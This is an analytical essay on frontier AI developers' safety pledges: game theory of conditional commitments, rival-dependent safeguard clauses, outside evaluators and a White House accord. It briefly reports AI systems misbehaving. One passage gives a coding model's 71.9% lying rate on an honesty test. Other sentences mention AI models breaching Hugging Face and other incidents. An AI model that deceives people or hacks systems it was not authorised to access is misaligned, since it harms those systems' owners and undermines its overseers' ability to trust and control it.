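Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still has no threshold for hacking ability, and its list of changes since February includes none, so Anthropic did more than the policy required when it held back Claude Mythos in April. The policy allows this, and Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. Its decision on Mythos is evidence that it means this. But Anthropic never promised such restraint, so a rival can't rely on it when deciding whether to slow down.

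The most important omission in Appendix A is a promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Fear of this situation led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. The promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so a single reckless company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

### When a conditional promise is enough

Whether conditional promises can work depends on what each company gains by breaking them. A simple game shows why. Developers A and B each choose to be careful or go fast. Each cell of the table lists the value of the outcome to A, then to B. The numbers are invented.

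| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 3 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Each company therefore does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither company gains by changing course alone. In one, both are careful, and in the other, both go fast. Both companies prefer the careful outcome, but each will be careful only if it is confident enough that the other will be too.

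Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. A then expects 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from going fast, so being careful is better for A if *p* is above two-thirds. A credible promise from B, "I will be careful if you are", can raise A's estimate above that level. Once A is careful, B has no reason to break the promise, since going fast would get it 3 instead of 4.

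Trust is harder to achieve with more rivals. If A faces five competitors, needs all of them to be careful, and gives each an independent 90% chance of being so, the chance that all five are careful is only 59%. A would then go fast, even though it thinks each one is likely to be careful. Anthropic's demand for strong evidence about all its competitors therefore makes sense, but for the same reason Anthropic will probably rarely get it.

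Conditional promises can also leave each developer waiting for the other to go first. If A and B each promise to be careful provided the other is, both can go fast without breaking their word. For the promises to take effect, one of them has to show first that it is being careful, in a way the other can check.

If going fast against a careful rival yields 5 instead of 3, each developer does better by going fast, whatever the other does. When B is careful, A gets 5 by going fast and 4 by being careful. When B goes fast, A still gets 2 by going fast and 0 by being careful. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each they would get by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A's conditional promise no longer reassures B, because B can see that A would gain by breaking it.

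A penalty can fix this. Suppose an enforcer, such as a regulator or a court, imposes a penalty of *f* on any company that goes fast.

- Against a careful rival, going fast now pays 5 − *f*. This is less than the 4 from being careful if *f* is above 1.
- Against a fast rival, going fast pays 2 − *f*. This is less than the 0 from being careful if *f* is above 2.

A penalty between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma back into an assurance game. Mutual care becomes an equilibrium again, but mutual speed remains one, so the companies still need to trust each other. With a penalty above 2, care is the best choice whatever the rival does, and the companies no longer need that trust. These figures apply only if the enforcer catches every violation. If it catches half, the penalties have to be twice as large.

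Companies might keep their promises without an enforcer if they repeatedly face the same choice between being careful and going fast. Suppose company A will be careful until company B cheats, and will then go fast forever. By cheating, B gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round. B gains nothing overall by cheating if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This only works if A can detect the cheating and there are later rounds. A company may think a single round decides everything if it expects whichever developer automates AI research first to stay ahead for good.

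Nobody knows which of these games developers are playing. A disaster would hurt the winner of the race too, and a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, which makes the payoff of 3 more plausible. But the commercial prize is enormous. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Companies may also have different payoffs. If A would get 3 from going fast against a careful rival and B would get 5, B will go fast regardless, and A, knowing this, will go fast too. Without a penalty, one company like B is enough to make everyone else's conditional promises worthless.

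### Can a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic justifies dropping its pledge by arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world worse off, not just harm the company. This can be true, but simple arithmetic shows that the conditions are fairly strict.

Suppose that over some period A's models have a chance *a* of causing a catastrophe and B's have a chance *b*. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

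1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Suppose B's risk is 10%. If A pauses and its risk falls to zero, the total is 10%. If A stays in the race with a risk of 1% and B's risk doesn't change, the total is 10.9%. Staying therefore makes the world safer only if A lowers B's risk enough, for example by doing safety research that B adopts. B's risk has to fall below (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), where *a* is A's risk if it stays and *b* is B's risk if A pauses. In this example, the threshold is about 9.1%.

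| A's own risk | Total risk if A stays and has no effect on B | Level below which A must bring B's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 19.0% | No reduction is enough |

A developer with a risk of 1% has to reduce B's risk by about a tenth, which seems achievable if its research is good and B uses it. With a risk of 5%, it has to cut B's risk almost in half. The argument for staying in the race is therefore much stronger for a developer that keeps its own risk very low. A developer that has to weaken its safeguards to keep up undermines its case for staying.

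The calculation leaves out the benefits of A's products, and it assumes that both catastrophes would be equally bad and that the two risks are independent. If both companies' models have the same flaws and would fail together, A adds less to the total risk than calculated.

The most doubtful assumption is that B's risk would remain at 10% if A paused. It might rise, because B could win A's customers and use the money to move faster, or because A could lose the influence it had used to restrain B. If B's risk rose to 12%, A would do better to stay, even if staying didn't lower B's risk below 10%. Anthropic has something close to this in mind.

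But A's pause might also lower B's risk, because B would be under less pressure to hurry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. A pause could interrupt that cycle. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have spurred others to address it. If A's pause brought B's risk down to 8%, A could justify staying only by getting it below 7.1%.

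The claim that a lone pause can backfire is therefore coherent, but nobody has measured the quantities that would show whether it applies to Anthropic. Anthropic has a strong financial interest in the answer, which is a reason to want someone else to check it.

### Safeguards that fall when a rival's do

Like Anthropic, some other developers tie their safeguards to their competitors' behaviour. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks it examined allow comparisons with rivals' models. The table gives the clauses, which differ a good deal, as they stood in October 2025. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite its framework.

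| Developer | How a rival's model matters | Limits on using the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Must acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for US regulation |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer has a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable ones | Must confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
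| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security levels if its model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | None specified in the clause |
| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model | None specified in the clause |
| Microsoft | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | None specified in the clause |
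| Amazon | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools | None specified in the clause |

OpenAI's clause is the narrowest. Meta's is potentially the most permissive, because a rival's release can keep a model below the threshold, leaving Meta with no safeguard to lower and no change to announce. Suppose a developer with Meta's rule had built a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once Moonshot published Kimi's weights, the developer could argue that its own model wasn't critical because attackers no longer needed it. Williams and colleagues note, however, that it is unclear how Meta applies its definition.

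In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic replaced its clause with a procedure. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish the comparison, explain how it affected the decision, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals already create. These changes make Anthropic more open, but they don't limit how much risk it may accept.

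The basic reasoning behind all these clauses is sensible, since a filter on A's model does little good if attackers can use B's. But Williams and colleagues show that many conditions must hold for A to drop the filter safely.

A first has to know that B's model is as dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, but developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added ASL-3 protections without having established whether the model needed them. B may also have safeguards that it hasn't disclosed. If A overestimates the abilities of B's model or underestimates B's safeguards, it will weaken its own safeguards unnecessarily.

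Attackers must also know about B's model and be able to switch to it easily, and many might not. A would-be terrorist may know only the most famous chatbot, or may lack the hardware and skill to run an open-weight model. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful to an attacker together than either alone. The argument hardly works for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it.

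Other industries also set safety requirements by comparison, but usually to keep standards from falling. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it could relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

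### How the baseline creeps

These clauses become more worrying when several companies use them at once, each comparing itself with the worst of the others. If five developers' models each carry an independent yearly catastrophe risk of 0.1%, the total risk is about 0.5%. If one developer then drops its safeguards and its risk rises to 1%, the total rises to about 1.4%. If the other four respond by relaxing their safeguards until each has a risk of 0.9%, they are all still more protective than the worst developer, but the total rises to about 4.5%. OpenAI's additional condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should prevent this if the company applying it estimates the effect correctly.

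The same thing can happen without anyone behaving recklessly. Suppose A and B both start at 0.1%, and each considers it harmless to be up to a tenth riskier than the other. B moves to 0.11%. A compares itself with B and moves to 0.121%. After 24 moves, the company that moved last is at about 1%, ten times the starting level, although each move looked small at the time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this kind of "risk creep".

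Risk creeps up because the baseline moves. If A and B instead measured their risk against a fixed point, such as the models available in 2023, a tolerance of one-tenth would hold both at 0.11% permanently. Companies could adopt a fixed baseline on their own, but each would still have a reason to abandon it when a rival did.

### Verdicts on Anthropic's change

Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 rewrite at first but later changed their minds. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its pledge and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and relied on the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, as it did. They think this was better than keeping a promise it would probably not have honoured. They also welcome the new risk reports, which Anthropic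 publishes every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. They point out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

Anthropic could arguably have kept the pledge but let an outside body decide when rivals were careless enough to trigger the exception. Anthropic could reply that no established organisation does this kind of work, but Williams and Freund think it could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

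They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with an unacceptable risk, because a report that admits to high risk will cause less of a stir than a broken pledge. They also fear that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the reports. And they argue that if the real problem is collective action, then by Anthropic's own logic it should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic is in a poor position to dispute this, since its own policy states that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

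Harsher criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center cited the loss of the pledge to pause and also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with people who want AI development to go faster. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

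The word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the February rewrite in a long public post explaining why it made the change. The signatories also don't address the argument that a lone pause could backfire. But they have a point about reputation. Anthropic earned some of its standing as the careful developer from a pledge that sounded firm, and it kept that standing after dropping the pledge. Williams and Freund, who are much more sympathetic to the company, also report that some people now trust its other commitments less.

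Anthropic's chief executive set out his position on pausing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), twelve days after the statement appeared. He argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is also conditional, but the condition is Anthropic's own belief, which no rival or regulator can check.

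Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. But if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, Lifland would have developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

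## Whether rivals follow a good example

A developer that cannot command its rivals or count on their promises can still try to influence them by example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this the "race to the top" and gives it as one of the reasons the company exists. If it works well enough, rivals will adopt good safeguards without being obliged to, and it will matter less who has the right to bind them.

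### The theory

Of the ways Anthropic can influence its rivals, Amodei discusses recruitment most in his November 2026 essay. Many of the people Anthropic hired joined because of a responsible practice at the company, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those employers "become much more interested" in the practice, "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also use the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

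The first three channels work through self-interest. A rival will copy a practice if the recruits, customers and good press it brings are worth more than it costs. To take invented figures, if outside testing costs $50 million a year and wins staff and contracts worth $80 million, even a rival that cares nothing for safety has reason to copy it. If holding back a model costs $5 billion in sales, a benefit of $80 million is far too small to justify it. The theory predicts that cheap, visible practices will spread and that expensive or hidden ones mostly won't. It also predicts that companies will choose a superficial version of a practice when outsiders can't distinguish it from a thorough one.

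Amodei admits that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads rivals to copy its race to superintelligence as well as its safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other employers to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

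Amodei's account of recruitment is plausible, but he has a stake in the theory, and he names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them. The evidence would be stronger if a rival had adopted a particular practice soon after Anthropic did, copied the demanding parts too, and kept them when they became expensive, and if other causes could be ruled out. For example, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, but both may simply have been reacting to the incidents.

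### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are probably the best evidence that rivals follow a good example. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and called it the first of its kind in a statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, most of which use Anthropic's basic structure of capability thresholds with matching safeguards.

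However, governments were involved almost from the start. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The Seoul promises of May 2024 then required companies to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in early February 2025, on or just before the deadline. xAI produced a draft that month that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The deadline, rather than admiration for Anthropic, explains why so many companies finished within days of one another.

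All twelve companies with frameworks had made the Seoul promise, but eight of the twenty signatories have no framework, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. Most likely, Anthropic gave the others a framework to copy, and governments gave them an occasion and a deadline for writing their own. Without the Seoul promise, there might well have been only a handful of frameworks.

### How far the thresholds differ

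Companies can copy the structure of a framework but fill it with very different content. Anterola and colleagues compared the three leading developers' thresholds for cyberattacks.

| Developer | Threshold for cyber capability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026) | None. The previous version described a worrying level of ability but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
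| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |

Anterola and colleagues think that Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's "High" level describe roughly the same harm, so the two companies could agree on a common version. Neither of the other two companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's "Critical" level.

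Even identical wording wouldn't guarantee the same result, because "severe scale" depends on what a company counts. Anterola and colleagues use one estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Two developers might both treat an extra $1 billion a year as severe and expect a new model to raise the damage by 1%. The one that starts from the worldwide estimate would expect $5 billion in extra damage and add safeguards, while the one that starts from the FBI's figure would expect $166 million and not add them. Anterola and colleagues regard the FBI's figure as only a lower bound, but no rule requires a developer to agree.

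These differences can turn a race to the top into a race to the bottom. If outsiders cannot compare thresholds, a company can adopt a weak one, release its models sooner and still claim to be as safe as its competitors. Those competitors then come under pressure to do the same. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, with companies free to set stricter thresholds. They add that enforcing the minimum would require an oversight body with the power to audit developers and impose consequences.

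### Whether companies keep their promises

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored all sixteen against detailed criteria, using their public disclosures. The average was 53%, and OpenAI did best with 83%. According to the wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry*, the original seven averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%. Results also varied widely by commitment.

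| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | 71% | 2 of 16 |
| Red teaming | 62% | 3 of 16 |
| Watermarking AI-generated content | 48% | 6 of 16 |
| Third-party reporting | 34.4% | 8 of 16 |
| Securing model weights | 17% | 11 of 16 |

This is roughly what we would expect if companies acted out of self-interest. Research papers attract recruits and cost little to publish, while good security is expensive and few customers or job candidates can judge it. But the study relied on public disclosures, so a company with excellent security that revealed nothing about it would score zero. The 17% shows how little outsiders can verify, and actual security may be considerably better.

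Pledges to pause are a harder test, because a company could lose its lead by keeping one. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped theirs. This doesn't prove that any of them copied another, but rivals can also follow a company that weakens its pledge.

The clearest reported case of a company exceeding its own limit involves xAI. Its August 2025 framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that finds out what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Gallagher reports that, a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

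This argument has some merit, since users of a coding tool seldom ask it for the kinds of statement that MASK tests. But xAI had presented the limit as a condition for deployment and announced the exception only when it needed one. Gallagher also argues that honesty matters more in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do, because a dishonest one is harder to control. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the 50% limit, which is a very lenient standard of honesty.

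Gallagher writes from the perspective of the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. He describes two more disputes in which, as in the first, the company that wrote the rule also decided what it meant. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cyber capability. Critics said the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. In the same month Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a puzzle test on which its Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. It first pointed to its tests of the older model, then said it had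 run additional ones.

### One example followed through time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic made this promise alone, but Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers, so he was not relying only on Anthropic's example.

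The first response came quickly. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that within a week a group of outside experts, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had published conditions that such programmes should meet. On 22 September OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training, but *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

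On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian report on the METR agreement (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz's account.

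| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have them | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
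| Redactions | Anthropic has no veto over publication but can remove material in set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining redactions | METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Transluce's terms are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, with no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to employee-like access, but it plans a broader assessment in early 2027, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's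 board.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

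Anthropic's more generous terms also have limits, although METR has already published a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judges that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, but it means that rivals have to trust conclusions they cannot check.

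OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic or responding to government pressure. Altman's pledge came soon after Amodei's and used almost the same language about access, which suggests imitation, or at least a wish not to look worse. But both men were reacting to the same event, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but clearly falls short of the pledge.

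Most likely, Anthropic's example prompted the pledge, and the accord then gave OpenAI an easier promise to keep. A promise brokered by government can spread a practice to more companies while setting a lower standard than the company that started it. Mowshowitz is still glad that OpenAI let credible outsiders in without being forced to. Because OpenAI lets the assessors describe their own terms, other people can see how far the two programmes differ, which gives OpenAI some reason to catch up.

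### The moratorium of 1974

Scientists have followed an example of restraint before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They promised to put off two kinds of experiment and asked researchers everywhere to do the same. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories had no power over other researchers, but as far as anyone knows, the others complied.

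In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions that matched the danger. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, issued guidelines for the research it paid for. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. Before the guidelines, laboratories had held back for about two years by following other scientists' example.

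Several conditions made this easier than it would be in AI. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the people running them knew one another. The researchers depended heavily on the same public funders, so they had reason to comply with a request the NIH was taking seriously, even before it issued its guidelines. They competed fiercely to publish first, but there was almost no industry yet. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in 1976. The letter also made a limited request. It covered only two kinds of experiment and proposed a meeting at which scientists would decide what to do next.

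Frontier AI still has few developers, but no shared funder could withdraw support from all of them, and they compete for an enormous market. A pause would apply to their main product, and nobody has agreed when it should end. Berg later remarked that the scientists of the 1970s could speak freely because most worked in public institutions, whereas many of their successors worked for companies. The NIH guidelines did not legally bind private firms, which followed them voluntarily.

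### Adopting a document and accepting a duty

A good example can show that a safeguard is practical. Before October 2026, a developer could argue that giving outsiders employee-like access was too dangerous or disruptive, but that is harder to argue now that six METR employees have worked at Anthropic with such access. A good example can also give rivals a text to copy, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did. But a rival that copies a practice to attract recruits may drop it when recruits lose interest, without wronging anyone.

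A duty matters most when complying is against a company's interests. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But a company under such pressure can judge its model leniently, reinterpret the rule or rewrite it, and one that has merely adopted a document is free to do all three. To accept a duty, it would have to give someone else, such as its rivals or a public body, the right to object.

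## Agreements between rival developers and the limits set by competition law

Companies can give one another a right to object by making an agreement. If developer B agrees to a safety rule, developer A needs no authority over B, because B has bound itself. How firmly B is bound depends on the kind of agreement and on competition law. In the United States, many agreements between rivals are legally suspect, even when safety is the stated reason.

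### Contracts, associations and pledges

Suppose two developers, A and B, agree that neither will release a new model until an outside team has tested it for hacking ability. If they sign a contract and B releases an untested model, A can sue. A court can then order B to compensate A for its losses or, less often, order B to stop.

But A's losses may be a small part of the harm. Suppose B gains $500 million by releasing early, A loses $50 million in sales, and hackers who use B's model do $1 billion of damage to other people. A court would normally award A about $50 million, which leaves B $450 million ahead. The hackers' victims have no claim under the contract unless A and B meant to give them one. A and B could write a larger sum into the contract, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that works as a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

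A and B could instead join an association whose rules require the test. The association could inspect its members and fine, suspend or expel those that skip the test. Expulsion would ruin B if insurers and large customers dealt only with members. If they also deal with non-members, B can avoid the test and the penalties by resigning just before its release.

The loosest option is a public pledge, which has no built-in judge or remedy.

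| | Who decides whether B broke its word | What B risks | If B leaves | If developer C never agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A court or arbitrator | Damages, sometimes a court order | B owes damages, unless the contract lets it withdraw | C owes nothing |
| Membership rules | The association | Fines, suspension or expulsion | B escapes future rules but loses the benefits of membership | C owes nothing, but may lose customers who prefer members |
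| Public pledge | Nobody in particular | Embarrassment | B announces that it has changed its mind | C owes nothing |

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum seems to go with better behaviour. Of the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments of 2023, the six with the best record of keeping them were the Forum's six members: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. But these six also had more money and public attention than most of the others, so membership may explain little of the difference.

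### The White House accord

The developers' most important recent agreement is a short safety pledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, when their leaders met President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The date, signatories and four-part plan are the same, so both names refer to one document. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

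The text is one page long, with the signatures on a separate page. It states that companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control.

| Layer | What the company should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | How much risk is too much |
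| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | How far the team must be from the people it checks |
| External assessment | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Who counts as independent, what access they get and what they may publish |
| Board oversight | Have an independent board committee receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company fixes problems | Whether the committee must stop a release while a problem remains |

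The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

The accord improves on pure self-assessment because it brings in an outside auditor and gives directors a reason to act. But each company still writes its own standard. If B designs its controls to keep the yearly risk of disaster below 1 in 1,000, an honest auditor can report that they work, even though the same controls would fail A's limit of 1 in 10,000. The companies could eventually agree on a shared limit at their regular meetings, but nothing obliges them to.

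Trump called the accord "morally binding", and if Meta appointed no outside auditor, the other five signatories and the public could fairly accuse it of breaking its word. But if Meta replied that a consulting firm it had hired for years was independent enough, its critics could only repeat their accusation. Under a legal duty, a judge could decide whether the firm was independent enough and, if it wasn't, order Meta to find another.

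Officials announced no means of enforcement. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as "voluntary on behalf of the industry", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Trump expected the companies to police each other because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. He also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues companies for misleading the public. A signatory that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might well break the laws against deception, but one that openly dropped its auditor would not.

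Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group could informally pressure a company that ignored the accord. That pressure would depend on who is in office and what they want, and the accord created no regulatory requirements for the group to enforce.

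Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used the same words. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, by contrast, treated the matter as more or less finished.

Outside opinion is also divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation in many ways, but concedes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One good argument for this view is speed. Congress is deadlocked on AI and Trump opposes new legislation, so the realistic alternative in September was probably no federal arrangement. The accord also had some effect within weeks, since OpenAI presented its November programme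 of outside assessments as a way of fulfilling it.

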